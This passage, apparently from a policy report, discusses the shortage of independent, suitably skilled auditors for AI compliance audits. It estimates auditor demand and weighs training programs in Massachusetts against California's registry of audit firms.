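Few people have both the right skills and independence. Most current assessors specialize in testing models, but a compliance audit also requires people who can examine security, internal controls and management decisions. Many assessors work for organizations that already have contracts with developers, and others work for governments. Under the same assumptions, demand would rise to 100 full-time auditors if each of the five developers had a full audit for each of four releases a year.

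Training 1,000 generalists, as Massachusetts did, would not meet this need. A smaller program could teach auditing to people who understand AI security or evaluation, and teach experienced auditors enough about AI to work with them. California's registry will show how many firms offer covered audits, but the state will also need to know how many of those firms have the relevant specialists and no disqualifying ties to a developer.
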